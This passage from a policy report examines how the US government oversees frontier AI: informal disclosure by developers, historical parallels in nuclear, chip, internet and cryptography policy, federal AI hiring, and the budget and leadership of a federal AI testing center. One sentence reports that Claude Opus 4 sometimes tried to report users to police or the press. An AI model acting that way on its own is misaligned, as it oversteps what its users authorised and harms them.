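Cowen says the United States already has a kind of "off the books" regulation, in which the major developers keep national security officials informed of their progress. If the officials saw something alarming, they would tell the president and Congress, and harsher rules would probably follow. Companies therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the officials and release fairly safe products. He thinks this arrangement has worked relatively well but cannot last forever. It also depends on officials being able to recognise an alarming model, which is the situational awareness that Egan and colleagues want funded.

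Egan and colleagues doubt that companies will keep sharing as much information when disclosure becomes more damaging to them. Anthropic drew criticism when it disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model would sometimes try to report users' serious misconduct to the police or the press, although later tests found similar behaviour in rival models. Lawyers reportedly advised another frontier developer not to help the government assess whether its models could assist with weapons of mass destruction, because the results might expose the company to lawsuits or regulation. Google promised in 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities, but its first document on Gemini 2.5 Pro was brief and came three weeks after the model's release.

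These cases show that candour can hurt a company, but none of them put much money at risk. A harder test would come if a developer found a danger that could delay its most valuable product by months while a rival was about to release something similar. The threat of regulation that Cowen describes would then have to outweigh the lost sales.

### Whether officials would use their power well

Egan and colleagues worry mainly that the government will act too late, while Cowen worries more about what it will do with its power. In *The AI arms race* (2026), an extract he posted on Marginal Revolution, he says the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself", and he cites the Vietnam War as a reminder that America is not always a force for good. He had already complained about Trump's dealings with companies such as Intel, and in *Donald Trump's Worst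 Idea* (2025) he accuses the president of turning big businesses into "arms of the government".

Other critics fear favouritism. R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer, a fellow at a libertarian think tank, as saying in June 2026 that the administration's priorities seemed to have shifted towards "taking down Anthropic". Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* warns that a government-run model might give more weight to the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times* depending on who was in power.

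Frazier and Rozenshtein think blocking formal rules makes such abuses more likely. Without rules, officials still intervene, but privately and on terms that vary from case to case. After a serious AI-enabled attack, a White House under heavy political pressure would have to improvise and would probably go too far. The two professors would rather have rules now, while there is time to think them through and people can contest them.

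Cowen partly agrees. In Marginal Revolution's *A simple model of AI governance* (2026), he says he trusts private companies with strong AI more than he trusts the government under any president. But he expects a government that feels it has no control to "lunge and take over the whole thing". So he wants officials to interfere all the time in limited ways that do some good for safety and give them "not too much control". Frazier and Rozenshtein also want limited intervention to prevent a takeover. They would put that intervention in writing, while Cowen values the ambiguity of the informal system.

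### The questions in dispute

Those who want government to fund or build AI, those who think access and authority are enough, and those who would leave development to companies disagree on these questions:

1. When governments paid for nuclear weapons, satellites and the early internet, was it the money that gave them knowledge and control?
2. Can agencies hire or borrow enough people who understand frontier models, and keep them?
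3. What would a public AI programme cost, and what would officials learn from it that they could not learn by studying companies' models?
4. Does government testing reveal dangers that developers have missed, and does it do so in time to matter?
5. When officials stop or delay a model, do they have good reasons, and do they treat similar companies alike?
6. How much influence can the government gain by buying AI when developers have so many other customers?
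7. Do companies keep voluntary promises once these become expensive, and would laws or licensed auditors work better?

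## What defence funding gave governments in earlier technologies

The US government paid for the atomic bomb and kept a great deal of power over it. It also bought nearly all of the first integrated circuits, which gave it influence over the technology for a few years. It built the network that became the internet, but slowly lost control of it. Cryptography is the closest parallel to AI, because companies and academics caught up with government experts who had once known far more than anyone else.

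### Nuclear technology

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, nearly all of it from the US Army's budget. Companies and universities did much of the work under contract. DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford, for example, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. But the Army's managers had to decide which ways of enriching uranium to fund before anyone knew which would work, and they funded more than one. Making such decisions taught them a lot about the technology.

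After the war, Congress gave officials much more control over atomic technology than a paying customer would have. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the country's enriched uranium and plutonium and almost all the plants that could make them. The Act also created a category of secret information called Restricted Data, which covered nearly everything about making atomic weapons. It was secret from the moment somebody thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government or taken its money.

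In 1979 the government used this rule against *The Progressive*, a small magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and public sources. A judge blocked his article in March, and the order lasted six months, until the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The law gave the government this power even though it had paid for none of Morland's work.

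The government loosened its control of the civilian nuclear industry in stages, allowing companies to own reactors from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964. The American monopoly on the bomb had already ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. Britain followed in 1952, although the 1946 Atomic Energy Act had cut it off from American research. The government still controls nearly all weapons material inside the United States. Physical ownership helps because a thief would have to carry plutonium away, whereas a spy could copy an AI model's weights much like a document.

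### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit puts many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor, and today's AI chips descend from the first ones. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Corporation paper, describes how the armed forces tried to shrink electronics in the 1950s and mostly backed approaches other than the integrated circuit. The Army put $26 million into one of them. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working integrated circuit in 1958 without government money, though he knew the government was interested. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor then saw how to manufacture them in quantity.

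The Air Force soon gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract, but large orders for integrated circuits mattered more. Private customers were doubtful, and IBM decided against using the circuits in its new 360 series of computers. In 1962 NASA chose them for the computer that would guide Apollo to the moon, and the Air Force did the same for its Minuteman II nuclear missile. The Apollo computer took 200,000 of them at $20–30 each, according to Computer History Museum's *1962*, and by 1965 the Minuteman programme was buying more than Apollo.

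Slomovic gives the federal government's purchases, including NASA's, for each year. The government figures for 1962 to 1964 are estimates.

| Year | Government share | Shipments to government ($ million) | All US shipments ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 16 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 41 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 79 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 148 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 228 |
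| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 312 |

The government's purchases grew almost thirtyfold in six years, but its share fell by nearly two-thirds. Its early orders had given manufacturers the practice they needed to cut costs, and lower prices attracted commercial customers, which made the government a less important buyer.

The government could be demanding while it was the main buyer of integrated circuits. The Air Force set exacting requirements, gave manufacturers detailed feedback on their circuits' performance, and had them share their know-how with a second supplier. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Noyce estimated that an initial $2 million of government money had led to about $100 million of research and development, much of it by companies that wanted the orders.

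However, companies were wary of the conditions that came with defence funding. Bell Labs, which invented the transistor in 1947, feared that the military would classify it, and told the armed forces only a week before it told the public. It could wait that long because it had paid for the research itself.

By the late 1970s the Pentagon had trouble getting the most advanced chips, because commercial manufacturers had bigger customers with easier demands. In 1979 it started a programme to develop faster military chips, and the programme's cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices did not take part, citing possible secrecy rules as one reason.

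### The internet

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) paid for the ARPANET, which linked its first computers in 1969. Several of the officials in charge were computer scientists. Robert Kahn helped design the network while working for a contractor and joined the agency in 1972. He and Vint Cerf then developed TCP/IP, the rules that computers on the internet still use to communicate. This fits Kim's view that the state learned about the internet by helping to create it, as well as by paying for it.

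ARPA decided who could connect to the ARPANET and could order changes to its technical rules. It told every computer on the network to switch to TCP/IP at the start of 1983, and in 1982 it briefly blocked traffic that used the old rules to show stragglers that it was serious.

By the mid-1990s the federal government could no longer decide which rules computer networks used to exchange data. From 1990 a federal standard required agencies to buy equipment that supported OSI, a rival to the internet's TCP/IP rules. Most users stayed with TCP/IP, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. By then the ARPANET had closed. Its main successor, funded by the National Science Foundation, restricted commercial traffic, so companies built their own networks. The foundation shut down its main network in April 1995. Until 2016 the Commerce Department kept some influence through a contract covering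 the internet's central directory of names and addresses.

In a book review, *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with virtually no financial support while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI. Berners-Lee worked at CERN, a physics laboratory that European governments pay for, so public money helped him. But no American official had commissioned the web or could set conditions on it.

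### Cryptography: the experts lose their monopoly

Until the 1970s, the government controlled almost all cryptography research in the United States. Leung's 2019 Oxford doctoral thesis on the politics of important new technologies, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, describes how the NSA lost that control. The NSA had known far more than a funder normally would, because it employed many of the world's best researchers and kept their work secret.

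In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. Each person has a public key that anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key that unlocks it. Three researchers at MIT soon turned the idea into a practical method called RSA. British government codebreakers had discovered much the same methods a few years earlier, but keeping them secret did not prevent the Americans from discovering them independently.

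The NSA tried several ways to restrict outside work on cryptography. In 1977 it told the National Science Foundation, the main funder of public research on cryptography, that the law gave the NSA exclusive control of such research. A foundation official challenged this, and the NSA settled for reviewing grant proposals. The same year, an NSA employee warned a professional society that papers at an upcoming conference might break export law, but the conference went ahead. In 1978 the NSA tried to block two outside researchers' patents with secrecy orders, then withdrew both orders after public protests.

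The government was therefore helping to pay for the research that threatened the NSA's monopoly. But the money was ordinary science funding with no secrecy conditions, so it gave the NSA no control over the results.

The NSA had more success when it asked for cooperation. In the early 1980s many academics agreed to send it their papers, and it reportedly suggested changes to fewer than one in ten. This gave it an early look at outside research, much as voluntary testing now gives the Center an early look at new models. When the NSA demanded that Xerox suppress a paper by its employee Ralph Merkle, Xerox complied, but one of the paper's reviewers leaked it on the internet and the NSA gave up.

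The best example of the NSA's skill is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the government adopted in 1977 for businesses and its own unclassified data. IBM designed the cipher, and the NSA pressed for changes to the internal tables that scramble the data and for a shorter key of 56 bits, less than half the original length. Leung presents both changes as weakening the cipher, which many people suspected at the time.

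The tables turned out to be a strength. Around 1990 academics published a powerful new method of attack and found that DES resisted it unusually well. IBM and the NSA had known about the method since the 1970s and had prepared for it. But the short key was a real weakness. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, broke DES by trying keys on a machine that cost less than $250,000.

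The NSA shaped the Data Encryption Standard (DES) but could not control it afterwards. By 1987 the agency wanted companies to move to secret NSA ciphers in sealed chips, but the companies had already spent a lot of money on DES. The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) renewed DES in 1988 over the NSA's objections.

### The Clipper chip and the export rules

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed putting a "Clipper chip" in telephones. The chip used an NSA cipher much stronger than DES, but the government would keep copies of the keys so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. Companies did not have to use the chip, so the government offered to make products that contained it easier to export. The Justice Department also agreed to buy 9,000 devices from AT&T to get the market started.

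Apollo and Minuteman had started a market in this way, but their chips were also useful to other customers. Few people wanted a telephone that the US government could tap, and foreign buyers had even less reason to pay for one. Of 320 public comments on the plan, 318 were negative.

The design also had a flaw that let users bypass the eavesdropping feature and keep the strong encryption, as Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found in 1994. The chip used a code only 16 bits long to check the data that investigators needed, so a user could try forgeries until one passed, typically after about 65,000 attempts. Apart from the 9,000 devices the government bought, fewer than 8,000 were sold. A second plan, in 1996, to have private third parties hold the keys also failed.

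Export controls had more effect. Companies needed government approval to sell strong encryption abroad and rarely got it. Many did not want to maintain two versions of a product, so they sold the weaker one at home as well. Leung quotes the FBI as conceding that the controls may have slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States, where strong encryption was legal.

The controls became harder to defend as foreign competitors appeared. A trade association counted 210 encryption products made abroad, compared with 288 American ones, and some US companies supplied strong encryption through foreign subsidiaries. Free software was even harder to control. Philip Zimmermann released his encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, in 1991, and programmers in other countries, including some in Amsterdam and Auckland, helped improve it. The government began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann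 in 1993 and dropped it three years later.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995 because the government said he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A district court and then, in 1999, a panel of appeal judges agreed that the licence requirement violated the constitutional right to free speech. But the full appeals court decided to rehear the case, which set aside the panel's ruling, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. A judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003. Bernstein's victories put pressure on the government but set no binding precedent.

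The new rules, announced in January 2000, gave companies much more freedom to export encryption, especially in consumer products. The NSA and its allies had slowed the spread of strong encryption for more than twenty years. Because of their expertise, they understood early what was at stake and which ciphers were weak, but that expertise did not help them persuade customers to want a product built to let the government listen.

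The NSA then relied more on secrecy. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a programme to defeat commercial encryption, partly by weakening products and standards. One such standard was a random-number generator that NIST adopted in 2006, and two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that it could contain a back door. This kind of influence works only while it stays secret, and its discovery damaged trust in NIST, which now houses the Center.

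Frontier AI is easier for the government to control than cryptography because training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips, which officials can stop at the border, while a mathematician can invent a cipher with pencil and paper. That advantage largely disappears once a developer publishes the model's weights. Leung predicted in 2019 that the government's control over AI would probably grow through tools such as export controls. The Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves in 2026.

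### Defence money in AI's own history

Buchanan's claim that AI came almost exclusively from the private sector is, as he accepts, much truer of its recent, expensive development than of its origins. ARPA began paying for AI research in the early 1960s and for years was the main funder of the leading groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The Navy paid for the perceptron, a simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated in 1958.

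DARPA's most ambitious attempt was the Strategic Computing programme, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. That is roughly $100 million a year, ten times what the Center gets now, even before adjusting for inflation. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), the programme offered robotic vehicles to the Army, an AI assistant for pilots to the Air Force and battle-management software to the Navy.

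DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, won support in Washington by promising such applications, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Robert Kahn, the internet pioneer who by then ran DARPA's computing research, thought it foolish to predict what uncertain research would produce. War on the Rocks, a national security website, says the 1980s programme eventually collapsed. Much of its AI work relied on rules that programmers took from human experts, not on neural networks. Officials who remembered the programme could easily have misjudged what came later.

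Public money also supported research on neural networks. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues showed how a network with several layers could learn by passing its errors backwards, a method developers still use to train frontier models. The US Office of Naval Research helped pay for the work. Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked relying on military funding. Public research grants and CIFAR, an institute funded by Canadian governments and private donors, supported him there when many AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks.

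In 2012 Hinton and two students won a major image-recognition contest with a network they had trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Google bought their company the following year. The US and Canadian governments had helped pay for the ideas behind the network, but the researchers had published their main results and anyone could build on them, so public funding gave officials no say over what Google did next.

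### A smaller share of American research

The Pentagon's reduced role in AI is part of a much longer change. The figures below show what share of all US research and development (R&D) the federal government funded, and what share was for defence. The figures up to 2000 come from the National Science Foundation's *Trends in Federal and non-federal R&D expenditures*.

| Year | Federal share of US R&D | Defence share of US R&D |
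|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 53.9% | 48.0% |
| 1959 | 65.4% | 54.3% |
| 1964 | 66.8% | 37.0% |
| 1980 | 47.5% | 24.3% |
| 2000 | 25.0% | 13.5% |
| 2023 | 18.3% | about 9% |

The federal share for 2023 comes from *U.S. R&D expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector*, published by the National Science Foundation's statistics office (NCSES). The defence figure is a rough estimate based on War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026), which puts defence at about 49% of federal R&D, down from 85% in the late 1950s. It attributes the decline mainly to the growth of civilian research, especially in medicine.

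In 2017 dollars, federal research spending nearly doubled from $78 billion in 1964 to $148 billion in 2024, while business spending grew about sixteenfold, from $36 billion to $592 billion. Business spending has exceeded federal spending since 1980. Federally funded research fell from 1.86% of the American economy in 1964 to 0.63% in 2024, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026).

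A smaller share means that more new technology starts in companies that owe officials no progress reports, though it does not prove that officials know less. The gap between government and company spending is especially wide in AI. DARPA's "AI Next" campaign, announced in 2018, was worth $2 billion over several years. American companies spent $65 billion on AI research and development in 2023 alone, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026).

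## How agencies hire and borrow technical experts

When companies do most of the research in a field, they also employ most of the people who understand it. A federal agency can hire these experts, borrow them from another organisation or buy their time through a contract. US agencies have found plenty of willing candidates for AI jobs, but have had more trouble paying them, keeping them and using what they know.

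### Becoming a federal employee

To fill an ordinary civil-service job, a manager writes a description and the agency posts it on the government's jobs website. Personnel staff check each application against the written requirements, sort qualified candidates into groups, apply the legal preference for military veterans and send the manager a shortlist. The manager interviews candidates and makes a tentative offer, and the agency completes a background check before the new employee can start.

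Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, argues that these hiring rules, which were meant to prevent favouritism, now mostly cause delay. Mahmood wrote the paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Some good candidates never apply. A recruitment expert told Government Executive (2024) that many people want to work for the government but cannot understand the job descriptions or are discouraged by how long hiring takes.

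An agency with "direct-hire authority" can hire without sorting applicants or applying the veterans' preference when candidates are scarce, but it still has to advertise the job and check the person's background. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, has allowed direct hiring for technical AI jobs until 2028. At job fairs in 2024, some recruiters made tentative offers on the spot. Mahmood points out that direct hiring helps an agency choose among candidates but does little to attract them.

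"Excepted" posts are generally exempt from the competitive hiring procedure, so an agency can approach the person it wants. Most have the same pay limit as ordinary jobs, but NIST can pay a few senior scientists more.

People who join by any of these routes are subject to a criminal law that bars federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial stake. AI researchers often have to sell their shares in AI companies to comply. Those who leave a company usually also lose any shares they have not yet earned, and for a year they normally need permission to work on matters involving their former employer.

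### Borrowing people and buying their time

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets an agency borrow staff from universities, non-profits, state governments and federally funded research centres. The two employers agree in writing on the work, the dates and who pays. The borrowed expert can stay on the home employer's payroll while the agency reimburses some or all of the cost, so a well-paid professor does not have to take a pay cut. Companies cannot lend staff under the Act, which rules out most people who work on frontier AI.

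The Pentagon has a separate exchange programme for company employees. The company keeps paying the employee's salary, and the law bars the employee from seeing secrets that would be commercially valuable to the company, such as a competitor's plans. Mahmood wants Congress to extend the programme to AI jobs across the government. Agencies can also appoint "special government employees", who keep their private jobs and work for the government part-time.

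Guest researchers work beside an agency's staff, but another organisation pays them or they fund themselves. According to NIST, the Center offers such arrangements and collaborations with non-profits. Guests sign an agreement about confidentiality and who owns the results. They are not federal employees, so they cannot make decisions for the government, and the criminal law on conflicts of interest generally does not cover them.

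Fellowship programmes recruit experts in groups and place them in different agencies. The government pays the fellows in some programmes, and charities pay them in others.

An agency can buy expertise through a contract by describing the work, inviting bids and picking a firm. The firm decides what to pay its staff, although on many contracts the government limits how much of each salary it will reimburse. Most scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories also work for contractors, so federal pay scales do not apply to them. Other agencies can pay a laboratory for a specific project or borrow one of its scientists. Many of these scientists already have security clearances, which can take outsiders six months or more to get.

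The times in the table are rough and leave out any wait for a clearance.

| Channel | Time to start | Pay limit | Conflict-of-interest rules | Typical stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary civil service | About 100 days | $195,200 (2025) | Full federal rules | Permanent |
| Direct hire | Often some weeks less | $195,200 (2025) | Full federal rules | Permanent or a fixed term |
| Excepted post | Weeks to months | Usually $195,200; more for some senior scientists | Full federal rules | Often one to four years |
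| Personnel Act exchange | Weeks to months | Home employer's salary | Most federal rules | Up to two years, or four with an extension |
| Pentagon exchange | Months | Company's salary | Federal rules, plus limits on commercial secrets | Three months to two years, or four with an extension |
| Special government employee | Weeks to months | Daily rate or unpaid | Somewhat lighter federal rules | Up to 130 days a year |
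| Guest researcher | Weeks to months | No federal salary | Terms of the agreement | Months to a few years |
| Fellowship | Months, in yearly rounds | Federal scale or a grant | Depends on who employs the fellow | One to two years |
| Contractor | Weeks under an existing contract, months for a new one | Set by the firm, with a limit on refunds | Firm must disclose conflicts | One to five years |
| National laboratory staff | Weeks to months | Set by the laboratory | Laboratory's own rules | Length of the project |

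### What an engineer gives up

In 2025, the highest salary on the ordinary federal pay scale was $195,200, and bonuses could raise total pay to no more than $250,600. Mahmood compares this with pay at AI companies, where the median software engineer earned more than $500,000 according to Levels.fyi, a website that collects salary reports from employees. An engineer earning $500,000 who took the top federal salary for two years would give up about $610,000, or about $500,000 with the largest possible bonuses.

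The comparison probably overstates the difference in cash, because pay at these companies usually includes shares, which can lose value. But it uses an ordinary engineer's pay, and Meta reportedly offered one recruit a package worth as much as $1.5 billion, enough to fund the Center at its present appropriation for 150 years.

Pay is probably not decisive for everyone. UK AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000, close to the top of the ordinary American pay scale, and has still recruited researchers from leading AI companies. Mahmood acknowledges that many top researchers choose an employer for its mission or because it feels like a start-up. The government can offer a mission, but it would not feel like a start-up to many researchers.

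Mahmood suggests letting each agency hire up to 20 AI experts on the terms the Pentagon already uses for "highly qualified experts", whom it can pay extra and hire without following the usual rules. The Office of Personnel Management can also raise the pay limit for posts it considers critical.

### Recruitment and dismissals since 2023

President Biden's AI order of October 2023 launched a "talent surge". Applications to the government's technology recruitment programmes for AI work rose by an average of 288% in the first month, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*. Nextgov/FCW's *Here’s how the government’s AI and tech hiring surge is going* (2024) reported that agencies had hired more than 150 people by April 2024 and planned to hire over 500 more in the 2025 fiscal year. OPM (2024) put the total hired after about a year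 at over 250 "AI practitioners".

Buchanan's estimate of probably more than a thousand is about four times as high as OPM's count. He counted two years of hiring across many agencies to build the government's ability to make AI policy, so he may well have included lawyers, policy staff and others whom OPM left out. Even OPM's count includes many people, such as data scientists, who would not necessarily know how to test a frontier model.

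Many of these recruits were easy to dismiss when the Trump administration began cutting the federal workforce in February 2025. New federal employees have little job protection during their probation, which usually lasts a year. Brookings found that about a quarter of the government's AI job advertisements dated from 2024 or later, so many of the people hired were still on probation. The administration also closed 18F, a small team that built software for other agencies.

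In April 2025, while the cuts continued, the administration told every agency to find and hire more people with AI experience. Bennett, a journalist at *TIME*, wrote that the purge had undermined that effort. Agencies lost some senior people. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the activist Laura Loomer had got Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's chief AI officer, fired. He called Nguyen one of the best civil servants he had ever worked with. He also thinks the intelligence agencies have lost some of the people who understood AI best.

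According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a hiring freeze lasted for most of 2025. Hiring later resumed, but officials expected the government to stay far smaller than before. In December 2025, OPM announced the US Tech Force, which is meant to place groups of 1,000 fellows in agencies for one or two years. Over 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, or 35 for every place. That suggests many technologists are still willing to work for the government, but expressing interest doesn't commit them to taking a job, and fellows who do join may leave just as they are becoming useful.

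### The Center's money and staff

The Center had about $15 million to spend in 2026. Congress gave it $10 million, and the other $5 million was half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects in federal agencies. IFP notes that the loan was mainly for testing models and helping agencies use AI safely, a narrower purpose than the Center's present duties.

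Mahmood put the Center's full-time staff at 20 to 30 in March 2026, which is roughly what the appropriation can support. IFP estimates that an expert on $195,200 costs about $350,000 a year with benefits and overheads, so $10 million would pay for 28 of them and leave nothing for computing power. Raising the salaries of 25 people from $195,200 to $500,000 would cost another $7.6 million a year, less than a tenth of the price of one F-35. For a team this small, the pay rules are a bigger obstacle to matching company salaries than the total cost is.

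The administration has accepted that the Center needs more money. Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, told lawmakers in January 2026 that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The White House then asked Congress to give the Center $27 million for 2027. It prepared that request before Anthropic announced Mythos.

NIST could also have given the Center more money from its own research account, which holds about $1.1 billion. IFP says NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of that account. Moving 2% of this flexible money would have doubled the Center's budget.

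### Six times, eight times or eleven

UK AISI is much larger than the Center, but estimates of the gap differ. The Associated Press, in a figure carried by ABC News, puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times the Center's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says UK AISI has almost six times the Center's funding and more than three times its staff.

The two ratios most likely differ because the Associated Press used the $10 million appropriation and Transformer used the $15 million available. UK AISI has given its budget as £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound, which is 8.8 times $10 million and 5.9 times $15 million. The Associated Press's ratio of one-eighth implies a British budget of about $80 million, so it may have used a slightly lower budget figure or exchange rate.

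Mahmood gets a third ratio, eleven to one, by adding up all the money committed since each institute began, which is over $330 million for Britain and $30 million for the United States. Canada and Singapore have also committed more than the United States, at $36 million and $39 million. The difference looks larger still relative to each government's budget. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on AI testing to match Britain's share.

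The six-to-one ratio is the most useful for judging what the two institutes can do this year, because staff can spend borrowed money as well as appropriated money. But the eight-to-one ratio is a better guide to what the Center can count on once the loan runs out.

The staff ratio implies at least 60 to 90 people at UK AISI. That may be low, since the institute has said it employs more than 100 technical staff alone. A larger team can have separate groups for biology, hacking and model behaviour, and can keep working if a few people leave. At the Center, losing three people could cut the staff by a tenth or more.

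### Three leaders in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the Center, but he was out after four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the department's statement that it had decided to go in a different direction. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still being onboarded. In other accounts, the White House made the decision. According to *Washington Post* reporting cited by MeriTalk, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

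Conflict-of-interest rules do not bar a company's former employee from running the Center. They would normally have required Burns to sell any Anthropic shares and, unless he got permission, stay out of decisions about the company for a year. Recusal would have been awkward for the head of an office that tests Anthropic's models, but his deputies could have handled those decisions. Removing him because of his old employer went much further than the rules require, and it gives other researchers reason to fear that they could lose a government job in their first week because of where they used to work.

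His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, but the department's April statement had presented Fall as the Center's next director without saying so. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as the Center's acting director. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

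### Moving closer to the White House

Under the administration's October plan, three of the Center's senior officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross in the White House. Reuters reported that a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the Center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

Critics have some grounds to fear that White House officials will soften or bury findings that would embarrass AI companies or the president. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed details of testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website in May without explanation, and that the administration stopped the Center from publishing its model assessments in June. A Republican senator also objected, arguing in a letter to the administration (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*) that more research by the Center's experts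 would help American developers compete.

The Center has still published some newer documents, which NIST lists under the Center's autumn 2026 name. They include draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027. But guidance on how to test models is much less likely to upset a company than the results of testing its models.

Supporters of the move think it could make the Center more influential. During the summer's disputes over Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models, the people with the most influence were in the White House and the Treasury. Officials who work near them may find it easier than officials in a standards body to explain a test result before a decision.

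So far there is more evidence that the Center has lost independence than that it has gained influence, though the case for greater influence is reasonable. The loss began well before October. Burns's removal and the halt to publication came months before the planned move, when the Center's leaders still worked in the Commerce Department. Working there gave them little protection from the White House, and around April Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the Center.

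Britain shows that an institute can be close to political leaders and still publish its work. UK AISI is part of a government department, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. (She is the same Leung whose thesis describes the NSA's loss of control over cryptography.) The Center seems to need two things most: permission to publish results that officials dislike, and a director who can stay in the job.

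### Whose outlook do they bring?

Mahmood says most of the Center's staff are technical experts with experience at frontier AI companies, research universities and start-ups. Staff who come from AI companies may bring their former employers' outlook with them. They may accept a company's own tests as good enough because they helped write those tests, or avoid offending a company they hope to rejoin at twice the salary. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to watch.

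The danger depends partly on how an agency gets its experts. Someone who has resigned from a company and sold their shares has less reason to favour it than someone still on its payroll. Mahmood's proposals tend towards the riskier arrangements. He would expand company exchanges and create a part-time "Tech Force Reserve" whose members keep their private jobs. Tech Force fellows already work under managers from the private sector. An engineer who tests a competitor's model for the government and returns to an AI company days later could do real damage without taking any documents.

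People also leave companies because they disagree with them. Paul Christiano, the Center's head of AI safety, led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended, then founded a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Some critics of his appointment in 2024 thought he worried too much about catastrophe, an unusual complaint about a recruit from industry.

Hiring no one from AI companies would leave the Center with few staff who had trained a frontier model. It would be safer to hire from several companies, universities and the national laboratories, and to keep staff from working on their former employers' models. But that is difficult with 20 to 30 staff. For example, if two of the Center's three best hacking experts came from the same company, the third would have to test that company's model alone.

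### Good advice that nobody has to take

A few excellent experts may also have little influence if the officials with power ignore them. Transformer says the Center has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but no law requires federal officials or AI companies to listen to it. In June 2026, the Center's staff seem to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that the testing had little influence on the decision, which it describes as a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

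The Center could also be left out of less heated decisions. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* reports that the White House did not name the Center among the agencies involved when it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

Transformer favours a stronger Center, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that supports work on AI safety. But Transformer's account of who took part in the decision is specific and consistent with the Center's absence from Gold Eagle.

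Buchanan's group in the Biden White House was also small, but it got limits on chip exports adopted in 2022 despite Nvidia's opposition. He says that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, "gave us a lot of rope". The Commerce Department also already had the legal power to restrict exports, so the group could recommend using it. The Center's experts know far more about frontier models than anyone in government did in 2022, but in the summer of 2026 they had no comparable sponsor and no power of their own to delay a model.

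## What a public AI programme would cost and provide

Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to build its own AI models but do not estimate the cost. The cost depends mainly on how ambitious the programme is. The government could run a laboratory that tests companies' models, give university researchers computing power, train specialised models for science, or set up a state-run developer to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

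| Programme | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up |
| Shared computing for researchers | About $430 million a year for a full national service |
| Public scientific models | About $13–30 million a project |
| State-run frontier developer | Probably over $1 billion a year |

### A testing laboratory

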